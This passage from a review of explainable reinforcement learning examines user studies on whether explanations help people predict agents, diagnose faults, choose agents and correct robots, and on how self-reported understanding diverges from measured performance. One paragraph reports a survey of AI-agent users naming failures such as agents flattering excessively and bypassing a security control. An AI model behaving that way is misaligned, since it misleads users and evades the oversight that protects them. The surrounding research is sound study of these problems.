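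*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026), which first appeared in November 2025, did test prediction. The study used teams of robots on a search-and-rescue mission, where each robot follows its own policy and sees only what is near it. A user can ask a program why certain robots didn't do a certain task. The program compares the situation with simulated missions in which those robots did the task, and reports the smallest set of conditions that was missing. Robots that act independently don't always finish tasks in a fixed order, so the program marks some conditions as uncertain. For example, it might answer that task B "may need to be completed" before robots 2 and 4 can do task C.

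For these "why not" questions, 21 participants saw a map on which the robots had failed a task, along with an explanation, and then predicted what would happen on a second map. Each participant used both the new explanations and those of a rival method, in an order that varied between participants. They made far more correct predictions with the new explanations. The average difference was almost three times the standard deviation of the differences across participants, which is very large for a user study.

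The rival method was weak, though, because it explained each robot separately and then merged the results. It could therefore miss conditions that depended on teamwork and include irrelevant ones. For "when" questions in the largest search-and-rescue setting, with nine robots, it listed 54 conditions, while the new method listed 11. The study's large gap between the methods may therefore reflect how confusing the rival explanations were. The study also didn't test people without explanations, and each person answered only two "why not" questions per method.

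Still, it shows that people can apply an explanation to a new case, at least when the explanation states a condition they can check. For example, they can check "Task B may need to be completed" on any map with a task B. A motorway participant who learned that the car should have slowed down in one crash was given no condition to check in the next.

People find it harder to work out the conditions for themselves. In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, completed May 2025, posted August 2026), 39 people learned the policies of two robots from demonstrations in small grid worlds. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package and lost points for every move and for driving through mud. Suppose the penalty is one point for each move and an extra three for mud. The taxi will then make a detour of two extra moves to avoid the mud, but not a detour of four.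 A participant who has worked out these penalties can predict the route on any map. The second robot could pick up a skateboard, after which it lost fewer points per move, and its trade-offs were closer and harder to learn.

Between demonstrations, all participants took short tests in which they drew the route they expected. One group only drew the route, and a second also explained their reasoning. A third group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then drew and explained the right one. Narayan borrowed the third group's task from mathematics teaching, where discussing wrong answers helps pupils remember a method. The wrong routes came from the most common mistakes in an earlier study, such as cutting through the mud to save a few moves.

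Narayan then tested everyone's predictions on new maps, both immediately and, for the 30 people who came back, a day or so later. The results supported none of the study's six hypotheses. The groups didn't differ significantly in correct predictions, in how serious their errors were, or in their ratings of understanding and effort. On the delayed test, the two groups that wrote explanations had improved slightly and the other had got slightly worse, which Narayan takes as a sign that the exercises help people remember a policy. But these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for correct predictions). Five of the 13 people who only explained their reasoning also didn't return, and the eight who did may have been more motivated.

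The choice of robot made a bigger difference. On the immediate test, people predicted the taxi significantly better than the skateboarding robot. This suggests that researchers could make an explanation method look good by picking an agent with a simple policy. Comparing success rates across studies, such as 65% in the coffee kitchen and 43% on the motorway, is therefore of little use.

Narayan also sorted the written explanations by type. Most participants reasoned about what the agent would gain and lose, and they generally predicted better than those who tried to copy earlier demonstrations or restated the task. The other categories had four people or fewer, so the comparison is tentative. If it holds, explanations should probably describe what an agent gains and loses by its choices, since people who think in those terms can work out a route they have never seen.

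### Planted and natural faults

A planted fault is useful only if it is hard to find. Olson and colleagues tried several before choosing an agent that couldn't see its own ship. An agent that saw only half the screen played only in that half, which made the fault obvious. One that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Hiding the barriers from the agent had no effect because it learned where they were, and an agent that couldn't see the aliens never learned to play well. The agent that couldn't see its ship played well enough to pass for normal, but it needed 160 million steps of training, compared with 50 million for the normal agent.

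Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted each agent by training it on a single unchanging scene until it depended on details of that scene. A well-trained agent would cope with a moved microwave in such a simple kitchen, leaving no failure to explain. They argue that any agent will meet something in the real world that it can't handle, and that a brittle agent in a simple world is a reasonable stand-in.

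Training the agent in only one kitchen probably made the explanations clearer too. The generated picture roughly shows that kitchen, so anything in the real scene that differs from it is a possible cause of the failure. If the agent had trained in a thousand kitchens, it could have arrived at the microwave from many different scenes. The program might then produce a picture that differs from the real scene in many ways unrelated to the failure, much like the nearest-neighbour frames that confused people in Space Invaders.

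The blind agent is also unusual because it never saw its ship during training, so it could learn to play without that information. If a robot's camera breaks after the robot is sold, its policy won't have been trained to act without the camera, and the owner will probably see far stranger behaviour than Olson and colleagues' participants did. That might make the fault easier to notice but its cause harder to identify.

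Participants also knew there was a fault to find. Olson and colleagues never showed anyone two agents without faults, so we don't know how often people would have wrongly blamed one. An owner at home would first have to decide whether anything was wrong.

Faults that arise naturally seldom occur alone. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) studied people's reactions to robot errors outside the laboratory and found that unaddressed errors could lead to further errors. After several errors in a row, people physically stepped in to help the robot in 69% of interactions, and in 46% they disengaged, for instance by looking at their phones or walking away. By the time someone asks what went wrong, the first error may be several steps back, and people who tried to help may have disturbed the evidence of it.

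Users can experience a failure even when the robot is working correctly. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of reactions to a medical robot's failures, separates these errors, which come from a mismatch or misunderstanding, from errors that start inside the robot, such as a broken sensor. Mismatches and misunderstandings are especially relevant to a personalised agent, such as the robot that brings an orange to someone who wanted only apples. An explanation designed to expose a blind spot would reveal none in this case, even though the user got the wrong fruit.

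The environments are also simple. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (August 2026) describes counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning agents as limited so far to settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. The Space Invaders, coffee and motorway agents all had discrete actions. For continuous control, the best evidence that counterfactuals help people diagnose a failure is still Peng and colleagues' 2023 study, which also used planted faults.

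Gajcin and Dusparic show that researchers with a simulator can mark people's answers about natural failures. They reran each crash with different actions and recorded which changes prevented it. This reveals how the crash could have been avoided, but not why the policy chose the action that led to it. To keep the marking simple, they tested people only on crashes that a single alternative could have prevented. Many other crashes had more than one solution, and ACTER found 2.36 per crash on average. In those cases, the right correction could depend on the passenger, since one might want the car to brake and another might want it to change lanes.

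## Whether people's reports of understanding match what they can do

In the motorway experiment, participants who saw fuller explanations became more confident that they understood the agent but no better at correcting its crashes, so ratings alone would have made the explanations seem successful.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the few researchers who test their explanations on people tend to rely on what participants report, and call an explanation successful without checking whether it helps anyone with the task it was meant for. Gyevnar and Towers would judge an explanation by its actionability, meaning its ability to affect what people do. *BXRL* (2026) repeats their call for objective measures.

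Questionnaires are cheap, and researchers can use the same one for a vacuum cleaner and a robot arm. A better argument for them, which Gyevnar and Towers accept, is that people have to want to use an explanation. Someone who finds an explanation tiresome may stop reading it even if it would have helped, and only that person can report finding it tiresome. The dispute is therefore about how much a rating can establish, especially when people rate their own understanding.

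### What a questionnaire measures

User studies commonly use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), in which participants rate their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 5. In the wording used by *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), the statements include that the explanations "are satisfactory to me" and that "I understand how the trained model works". Participants can easily be wrong about the second statement because it concerns the model as well as themselves, whereas they can hardly be wrong about their own satisfaction. The scale combines both kinds of statement into one score.

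The usual check on such a scale is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. If people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, their totals spread out widely and α approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, α is close to 0. Adding items also raises α. For equally variable items with an average correlation of 0.26, α is 0.41 with two items and 0.74 with eight.

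The 2018 paper reports an alpha of 0.86 for its scale. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) found 0.746 for the same scale, 0.729 for a trust scale and 0.684 for a distrust scale. These values are mostly acceptable, but they show only that the items within each scale are correlated, which could be because they all reflect how pleasant the explanation was to read. The 2018 paper also tested its scale on "good" and "bad" explanations with eight volunteers from the researchers' own institute. This tested whether people rate better explanations more highly, not whether people who give higher ratings understand more.

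*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared people's ratings directly with their understanding. The ratings used five items adapted from the same satisfaction scale. The 200 participants learned how a simulated AI, a classifier rather than a reinforcement learning agent, sorted line charts into two classes. Highlighting on each chart showed which part had decided the class. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

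The five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83), which implies an alpha of about 0.9 or more, but none correlated with prediction accuracy above 0.24. A questionnaire can therefore be highly reliable and still measure understanding poorly. For some groups, the researchers deliberately misplaced the highlighting so that it covered only 70% or 55% of the part that mattered. These groups predicted 54.4% and 52.5% of the classes correctly, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, yet 40% and 37% of their members agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With perfect highlighting, 59% agreed.

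### Testing understanding with tasks

Gyevnar and Towers propose five measures for people trying to find out why an agent behaves as it does. They illustrate the measures with a small grid game in which the agent controls a soldier who protects farmers from skeletons.

| Measure | Example with the soldier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Choose whether it will move north, south, east or west, or attack | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about a plan that takes hundreds of steps |
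| Goal | Choose whether it wants to protect the farmer, kill skeletons or die quickly | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | Choose whether it is heading for a bridge, a nearby skeleton or the skeletons' cave | Nobody has an agreed way to establish the true sub-goal |
| Change that would alter the action | Choose whether removing a skeleton or moving the farmer would make it act differently | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
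| Time taken | Record how long the participant takes to answer any of these | Very noisy |

Each test also limits which explanations researchers can compare. They can't use a next-action test for an explanation that states the next action, because participants could copy it. Counterfactual explanations cause the same problem when participants are asked what would have to change. For studies in which people work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring the team's score and how often the partners get in each other's way. They also recommend including a group that receives no explanation, which the motorway study lacked.

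Next-action tests are hardest to run when actions are continuous. Gyevnar and Towers suggest offering participants a few possible actions to choose from, but the researcher's choice of options then determines how hard the test is. Suppose a car is about to accelerate at 1.3 metres per second squared. If the other options are −4, 0 and 3, a participant who knows roughly how the car behaves will probably get it right. If they are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, even an expert might have to guess. The chance level is 25% in both versions, despite the difference in difficulty.

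Studies can also give people the policy and have them calculate its output. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), 34 people did this for driving policies that controlled acceleration and lane changes. They saw each policy as a decision tree, as the same rules in words, or as a neural network. People gave more correct answers with the tree than with the network (p < .05). They also worked faster with the tree and the written rules, and rated both as easier to interpret (p < .001 for each). Ratings and performance agreed here, perhaps because people could tell how badly they had done when calculating the neural network's output by hand.

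This solves the marking problem by testing something narrower. A participant can correctly calculate a steering angle of 0.08 without knowing whether the car is changing lanes or drifting. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), an earlier paper on the same type of tree, acknowledges that such numbers may mean little to users without further processing.

Researchers now combine the two kinds of measure, as in *ReShap* (November 2026). Participants work out an Atari agent's next action from a readable version of its policy. They also watch clips of agents following the original and the readable policies, and rate their trust in each from 1 to 5. The paper calls the rating task "trust calibration", but trust is calibrated only if people trust an agent more when it deserves it, so a rating of 5 for a bad agent would be a failure of calibration.

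### Guessing an agent's goal

In October 2025, Towers, Du and colleagues published *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, a large test of whether people can identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, an Atari game in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them. One agent earned a point for every dot, energy pill or blue ghost it ate. Another earned half a point for each time step it stayed alive. A third lost half a point for each time step, so it tried to die as quickly as possible.

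The researchers recruited 100 people online and showed them moments from the game, each with an explanation of what an agent was doing. Participants chose the agent's goal from the list of four and rated their confidence. They answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

- a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps
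- a sentence describing its next action
- a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action

After each set of four questions, participants rated their overall confidence, how easy it was to identify the goals, and how well the explanation helped them understand. The table gives average ratings out of 5. Guessing would get 25% of the answers right.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
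|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The figure for the reward forecast is less impressive than it looks. Participants identified the agent whose goal was to die 50.5% of the time because it was the only one with negative rewards, so they only had to notice the minus sign. Each goal accounted for a quarter of the questions, so accuracy on the other three must have averaged about 30%, which is close to guessing. The researchers could make the test fairer by giving another goal negative rewards, for instance by penalising the surviving agent when it dies instead of rewarding it for staying alive.

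Participants also did well with the sentence about the next action when the agent's goal was to survive, answering 46.5% of those questions correctly. But they answered "survive" to 36% of all questions with this explanation, whatever the agent's goal. Someone who always answered "survive" would score 100% on that goal and 25% overall. Saliency maps misled people more consistently, with the most common answer being wrong for all four goals.

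The video was the only explanation that clearly beat guessing for all the goals. It was also the closest to watching the agent play, but people who saw it were still wrong almost half the time. They often thought the agent that ate dots was after energy pills and ghosts, which is understandable because any Ms. Pacman agent will eat dots on its way to something else.

Going by the ratings, the researchers would still have picked the video as the best explanation. They would have put the reward forecast last and the next-action sentence just behind the video for understanding (3.50 compared with 3.56), even though participants did barely better than guessing with that sentence. Participants were also too confident. The paper's counts add up to 859 confident or very confident answers out of 1,600, and 38% of those were right, compared with 31% of the rest. With the next-action sentence, only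 20.8% of the 48 answers they were most sure of were right.

Towers and colleagues found no correlation between people's accuracy and their ratings of ease and understanding, and concluded that self-reports can't determine whether an explanation works. This goes a little further than the evidence. When nearly everyone is guessing, the differences between their scores are mostly luck, which ratings can't predict. Four questions per explanation are also too few to measure one person's ability. Someone who would be right half the time in the long run has a 31% chance of getting at most one of the four right. The researchers say they would ask more questions next time.

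Baer and colleagues asked each person 20 test questions. When the highlighting was perfect, ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43). When it was 85% correct, most of the correlations were close to zero, although some people in that group still predicted very well. So luck can't explain the whole mismatch, but ratings do carry some information when the explanation is good. A researcher who doesn't yet know whether an explanation is good can't tell whether the ratings are informative.

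Another objection is that the goal test was unfair to two of the explanations. A saliency map is meant to explain a single action, and it might help a mechanic discover that a robot is looking at the wrong object. Gyevnar and Towers themselves write that different explanations suit different audiences and purposes. The result is evidence against using saliency maps to identify goals, but they may still be useful for other purposes.

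### Recognising a strategy and choosing an agent

Someone buying a personalised agent may have to choose between several, so she needs to be able to tell what each one tries to do and which would suit her. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *GANterfactual-RL*.

The study used three Pacman agents trained with different rewards. One was trained on the game's ordinary score, which gives the most points for eating blue ghosts. Another earned points only for energy pills, and the third earned a point for every step in which the ghosts didn't catch it. Participants saw five important moments from each agent's games and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. For each agent, participants earned a point if they picked the right object and no wrong ones.

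A control group saw only the moments and the agent's actions. The other two groups also had a slider that gradually turned each picture into a counterfactual. For example, the agent might take a detour to a pill in the original picture but go straight to it when a ghost is removed, which suggests that it took the detour to avoid the ghost. One of these groups saw counterfactuals made with the method Olson and colleagues had used for Space Invaders, and the other saw ones made with a new method.

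The control group averaged 0.8 out of three points, the group with the older method 1.18 and the group with the new method 1.65. The group with the new method scored significantly higher than both the control group (p = 0.001) and the group with the older method (p = 0.038). The sliders helped even though the pictures were often wrong. When the researchers fed the new method's pictures back to the three agents, the agents took the intended action in only 46% to 59% of cases.

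The advantage may be somewhat inflated. Each group started with 30 people, and the researchers excluded anyone who never looked at a counterfactual, wrote nonsense or finished far too quickly. This removed seven people from the group with the new method and nobody from the control group, which had no counterfactuals and so could not be excluded for ignoring them. The remaining participants with the new method may therefore have been more careful on average than the control group.

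The same people then chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score the most points or to survive the longest. Neither type of counterfactual made them significantly better at this. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing well also requires knowing the game. People often assume the agent that survives longest will score the most, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts.

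The better explanations also did not make people more satisfied. On a five-point scale adapted from the satisfaction scale, the control group averaged 3.77 after the strategy task, and the group with the older method averaged significantly lower, at 3.20. The researchers had expected the new method to score higher than the control group, but their one-sided test gave p = 0.996. A value that close to 1 means that the difference went strongly in the opposite direction, so participants with the new method were probably less satisfied than those who had no explanations. Some complained about visual glitches in the pictures. Interpreting the counterfactuals also took extra work, and people may have rated them lower for that even though it helped them.

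People can also be satisfied with explanations that don't help them. A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but contains no useful information, as in "I recommend this because it is the best option." In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), participants reported satisfaction with placebic explanations, and satisfaction correlated only weakly with test results. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found that explanations people could act on raised participants' scores, but the final survey showed no significant differences. Researchers using only the survey might have concluded that empty explanations were as good as useful ones.

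*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) came closer to testing whether people can choose an agent that fits a particular preference. Its agents moved around a 5 × 5 grid and had to shoot a dragon, sometimes with a tree or a wall in the way. One agent walked around walls to keep its penalties low, while the other chopped through them to finish quickly. Participants studied ten situations for each agent, with counterfactuals, and then predicted its action in ten new ones without help. One group saw counterfactuals from Huber and colleagues' method, and the other saw counterfactuals from RACCER, which looks for changes that the agent could bring about in a few likely moves.

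After exclusions, 121 people remained. Those with RACCER's explanations predicted 76.19% of the actions correctly, compared with 70.94% in the other group (p = 0.0185). The RACCER group also rated its explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and complete, though not as more trustworthy or reliable. Ratings and accuracy rose together, as they did in Singh and colleagues' coffee-making study.

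Participants then said which agent they would choose to keep costs low, however long it took, and which they would choose to finish quickly, whatever the cost. With two agents, guessing would be right half the time. The RACCER group was right 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%. Overall, 135 of 242 choices were correct, or about 56%, so people who could predict roughly three quarters of the agents' actions could hardly tell which agent kept costs lower.

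This may be because two agents can have different goals and still usually behave alike. If both agents would act the same way in nine situations out of ten, a participant could score 90% on a next-action test without noticing a difference between them. Her choice of which agent to buy should depend on the tenth situation, where there is a wall in the way. Researchers could make a next-action test more relevant to personalisation by including more situations in which the agents act differently.

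Results from objective tests can therefore differ from each other as well as from ratings. This also happened in Baer and colleagues' study, where 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the classes correctly with perfect highlighting, but only 12 of the 23 could describe the pattern that the AI used. Nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. Some of these 11 may have understood the pattern but struggled to put it into words, while others had probably learned to read the highlighting without learning the rule. These results don't refute Gyevnar and Towers' argument, but they do mean that researchers need to choose a test that resembles what the user will have to do. For a personalised agent, that task will often be picking the agent that fits a preference.

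### What only participants can report

Towers and colleagues could find overconfidence only because they had collected both answers and confidence ratings. Gyevnar and Towers give this as a reason to keep questionnaires, since an explanation that makes people wrongly confident may leave them worse off than no explanation.

Questionnaires can also reveal effects that do not show up in scores. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, published in August 2026, Fernandes and Sardinha had 38 people play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Each person played with a reinforcement learning agent that repeatedly chose a small job, such as putting an onion in the pot, and then carried it out. For 14 people, the agent gave no announcements. Another 14 saw on-screen text saying what it was about to do, and the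 remaining ten heard the same announcements spoken aloud.

The explanations had no significant effect on game scores, which averaged 125 without them and 114 with them (p = 0.136). Text and speech also produced similar scores and workload ratings. But participants rated their bond with the agent, on a scale from 1 to 7, at an average of 4.65 with the silent agent, 4.26 with text and 3.23 with speech. The groups differed significantly even after correction for testing 13 scales (p = 0.003).

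Participants' comments suggest a reason. The agent reconsidered its job at every time step, so it often announced one thing and did another. One person who had read the announcements wrote that it "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B or C". Fernandes and Sardinha think that speech led people to expect the agent to do what it said, and also made it obvious when it didn't. This is plausible, but the group that heard speech was small, and the voice varied with each participant's browser, so some people may have disliked the voice itself. Researchers could test the explanation by repeating the study with an agent that always finishes the job it has announced, which should restore the bond if the explanation is right.

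The bond scale had a respectable alpha of 0.76, but three of the other scales were much less reliable. Perceived safety had an alpha of −0.08, so its items tended slightly to move in opposite directions. Trust had an alpha of 0.41, partly because the scale had only two items, and positive teammate traits had an alpha of 0.59. None of the three differed significantly between the groups, but because the scales were so unreliable, this is weak evidence that explanations left trust or perceived safety unchanged. Readers can see this problem only if a study also reports alpha for its less reliable scales.

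Self-reports are also one of the few ways to learn about experiences outside the laboratory. In October 2026, Mittal, Neville and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents that write code, search the web and handle office tasks (*Babysitting AI Agents*). The researchers first asked them to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the study was about. Participants then read short scenarios covering five of 23 types of failure and said whether each had happened to them.

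The two methods gave very different results. Of the 16 people who read about an agent that flattered or apologised too much, 13 said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Across all types of failure, how often people recalled one did not correlate with how often they recognised it in a scenario. An owner who can't think of any complaints about her robot may therefore remember several once she sees a list. The scenarios probably give better estimates, although a vivid description could persuade some people that they had seen a failure when they hadn't.

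Participants also reported how serious a failure seemed and whether they would delegate to an agent again after it, which no accuracy test could measure. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who found it plausible but had never experienced it. They were also more willing to delegate again. Researchers who ask people to imagine a robot's mistakes may therefore get harsher answers than the robot's owners would give.

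Users can report only the failures they notice. The types of failure that participants considered most serious, such as an agent bypassing a security control, tended to be the ones they thought hardest to detect (a correlation of −0.61). Their seriousness ratings also don't measure how much work a failure caused. One participant discarded all of an agent's changes and redid the task by hand, but rated the failure as only slightly serious and said they would probably delegate to an agent again.

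## Whether explaining an agent's failure leads to an agent that fits the user better

An explanation can help people understand an agent's failure without leading to a better agent. Suppose a robot carries a mug of coffee too close to its owner's laptop, and she correctly works out that nobody has taught it to keep its distance. She guides its arm along a wider route, but while concentrating on the laptop she lets the mug tilt. The robot now has a demonstration in which the coffee spills.

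The experiments on diagnosis didn't test whether explaining a failure leads to an agent that fits the user better. When Peng and colleagues retrained their policies in 2023, an oracle supplied the demonstrations rather than users. Gajcin and Dusparic's participants proposed corrections, but fuller explanations didn't improve the corrections, and nobody trained an agent on them.

Even feedback that looks better may not produce a better agent. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), novices remotely steered a robot hand to place a mug, using a display that drew the hand in one of three ways. People who saw a drawing that emphasised the thumb and index finger succeeded in 441 of 600 trials, compared with 320 for those who saw the hand's real shape. The researchers then trained the same kind of policy on each group's demonstrations, once with each of two representations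 of the robot's observations. Demonstrations from the group that had succeeded most often produced the weakest of the novice-trained policies with one representation and the strongest with the other.

### Two measures of reward recovery

Researchers usually measure reward recovery in one of two ways. One is the correlation between the learned and intended reward functions:

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(R̂ᵢ − R̂̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(R̂ᵢ − R̂̄)²)

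Here Rᵢ is the intended reward for behaviour i, R̂ᵢ is the learned reward, and the bars mark averages. The other measure, normalised reward, is the intended reward of the behaviour that the learned function ranks highest, scaled so that the worst available behaviour scores 0 and the best scores 1.

The two can disagree badly. Suppose a robot can take five routes across a table, and two learning methods produce the reward functions below. One swaps the best two routes. The other ranks the best route first but reverses the order of the rest.

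| Route | Intended reward | "Swapped" function | "Reversed" function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Correlation | | 0.9 | 0 |
| Normalised reward | | 0.75 | 1 |

The swapped function sends the robot along route B, which is worth 3 out of 4. The reversed function sends it along A and gets a perfect score, although its correlation with what the user wants is zero. If someone then puts a vase in the way of route A, the swapped function sends the robot along B, the best route left, and the reversed function sends it along E, the worst. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues use a similar example in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) to argue against judging a reward function only by the behaviour it produces. They also point out the opposite error, in which a correct learned reward function looks bad because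 training a policy on it went wrong.

Correlation is also limited because it depends on which behaviours the researchers include. A function can score well on a typical sample and still be wrong about the unusual behaviour that a robot finds when it searches for the highest reward. *STARC* (2023) makes this objection to checking a learned function on any fixed test set. Comparing rewards step by step can also understate how similar two functions are. A function that adds reward when a robot approaches the table and subtracts it when the robot leaves may produce the same best route as one without that reward, yet the two correlate imperfectly. Gleave and colleagues' measure removes such differences before it calculates the correlation.

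Any flaw in how the researchers describe behaviour also affects both measures. In a kitchen test by Merker and colleagues, a robot arm carried a knife past a stove and a cat. When the stove was the neglected feature, the methods differed greatly in normalised reward, but their motions looked much more alike. The score used the distance to the centre of the cooktop, and a robot can be far from the centre of a large stove while passing close to its edge.

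### How a program finds what a teacher neglected

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026), Merker and colleagues start from demonstrations that cover some of the user's wishes better than others. They use the same mug-carrying task as in their later study of comparison questions. Someone guiding the arm by hand can't easily attend to the mug's tilt, its height, the laptop and the person all at once.

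Their program identifies features the teacher probably neglected by measuring how much each one varies across demonstrations. If the mug passes 10, 30 and 50 centimetres from the laptop in three demonstrations, the variance is 400. If its height is 19, 20 and 21 centimetres, the variance is 1. This suggests that the teacher was controlling the height and not the distance. But some features vary more than others whatever the teacher does, so the researchers simulated teachers who attended to every possible combination of features. They recorded how much each feature varied when a teacher attended to it and when she didn't. The program compares the real demonstrations with these records and picks the most probable set of neglected features.

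A feature can also vary because the user doesn't care about it. To separate the two possibilities, the researchers give each feature its own rationality level β, which stands for how closely the teacher attended to it:

P(motion) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Here φ₁ is a motion's score on the first feature and θ₁ is how much the user cares about that feature. The demonstrations reveal only the product of β and θ. If that product is close to zero, either the user doesn't care or she wasn't paying attention.

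Suppose a user cares equally about the laptop and the tilt of the mug, so both values of θ are 1, and she can demonstrate one of two motions. The wide route scores 2 for distance from the laptop and 1 for keeping the mug upright. The steady route scores 0 and 2. If she attends to both features (both values of β are 1), the totals are 3 and 2, so she demonstrates the wide route 73% of the time. If she forgets about the laptop, its β is 0 and the totals are 1 and 2, so she demonstrates the steady route 73% of the time. In a program that assumes full attention, these latter choices would fit a user who gives the laptop no weight.

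The program resolves the ambiguity by asking for more demonstrations that focus on the neglected feature. When it learns from these, it sets β high for that feature and low for the others. For the original demonstrations, it does the reverse. Each set then counts mainly as evidence about the features the teacher was attending to at the time.

In simulation, this method recovered the intended reward function with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about randomly chosen features. The advantage was less clear for the mug's height above the table, because teachers who attended to the other three features often kept the mug low anyway.

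For personalisation, the weakest part is a filter that runs before all this. A language model removes features it judges irrelevant, following a prompt about what "a typical human" would consider necessary. This spares people questions about the apple on the table, but the program would also never ask the rare user who does mind about it.

### Twelve people and a real arm

Merker and colleagues then tested whether an explanation helps real people give better corrections. Twelve participants, most with some experience of robots, guided a physical Franka arm by hand. In the condition without guidance, the experimenter only asked for demonstrations. In the second, participants first watched the arm carry the mug in the way it had learned so far. In the third, the experimenter read aloud that the robot was uncertain about a particular feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and asked participants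 to focus on it.

Every participant completed all three conditions, with two participants in each of the six possible orders. Each condition had a practice round and then two tasks. The original demonstrations had neglected the person in one task and the laptop in the other. Participants gave three demonstrations per task, 216 in total across the study. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested how people use a correct explanation and did not test whether the program can find one.

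The preference was assigned, and the experimenter reminded participants of all four goals before each condition. This ruled out indifference, which in a real home the program would have to distinguish from neglect. The original demonstrations were also the same for everyone, so participants were making up for someone else's omission.

| | No guidance | Watched the robot | Told the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
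| Change in normalised reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The explanation condition did significantly better than both others (p < .001). It was also the only condition in which the extra demonstrations improved the learned reward function on average, while in the other two they made it slightly worse. The improvement was small, about 2% of the distance between the worst and best motions.

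Neither workload nor preference differed significantly. Merker and colleagues suggest that workload stayed the same because people moved the same arm through the same task whatever they were thinking about. Those who preferred to watch the robot first liked having a concrete motion to correct, and one described making the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". But participants who watched first often misjudged the fault and emphasised the wrong feature, while those who heard the explanation nearly always reported emphasising the feature it named.

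### What came from the person and what from the algorithm

The three conditions differed in how the program learned as well as in what participants heard. The program gave extra weight to the named feature when learning from the new demonstrations, but only in the condition with an explanation. Merker and colleagues limited the weighting this way because participants had been told where to look only in that condition. In the other conditions, weighting a feature would have meant guessing what participants were paying attention to.

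To check how much the special weighting mattered, the researchers relearned the reward functions from the same explanation-guided demonstrations without it. The change fell from +0.021 to −0.017, almost exactly what people achieved with no guidance. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the gap narrowed substantially and the remaining differences were no longer significant (p ≥ .183), although the trend still favoured the explanation.

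Most of the measured benefit came from the algorithm's assumption about where people were looking, and the study didn't establish that explanations make demonstrations more useful. With 12 participants, it could easily have missed a modest effect. The program had already identified the neglected feature before anyone gave an explanation, so it could have applied the weights without telling the participants anything, which would have captured much of the gain in this study.

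The explanation changed how people moved the arm, but mostly not in the way one would hope. On average, participants kept the mug hardly any further from the person or the laptop than without guidance (a score of 0.418 compared with 0.412 for the person, and 0.380 compared with 0.378 for the laptop). But when the explanation named the person, participants' average distances from the laptop varied more than three times as much as without guidance. They had focused on one feature, as instructed, and taken less care with the others.

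This probably explains why the weighting made such a difference. An algorithm that treats all demonstrations alike would infer from the new carelessness about the laptop that the laptop doesn't matter, so a focused demonstration could do harm unless the algorithm accounts for its focus.

Participants also interpreted the explanation differently. When told that the robot was uncertain about "distance to the laptop", some moved as far from the laptop as they could. Others demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer than they had without any guidance. Both responses are sensible, because the explanation included the name of a feature but not what the robot does wrong. Merker and colleagues suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour along with the feature's name.

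Their October follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, tested explanations and targeted comparison questions separately. To target its questions, the program keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about well-covered features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features carry almost no weight. Targeting alone and explanations alone helped about equally (p = 0.976 for the difference), and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also reduced workload this time, from about 25 to about 17 out of 100.

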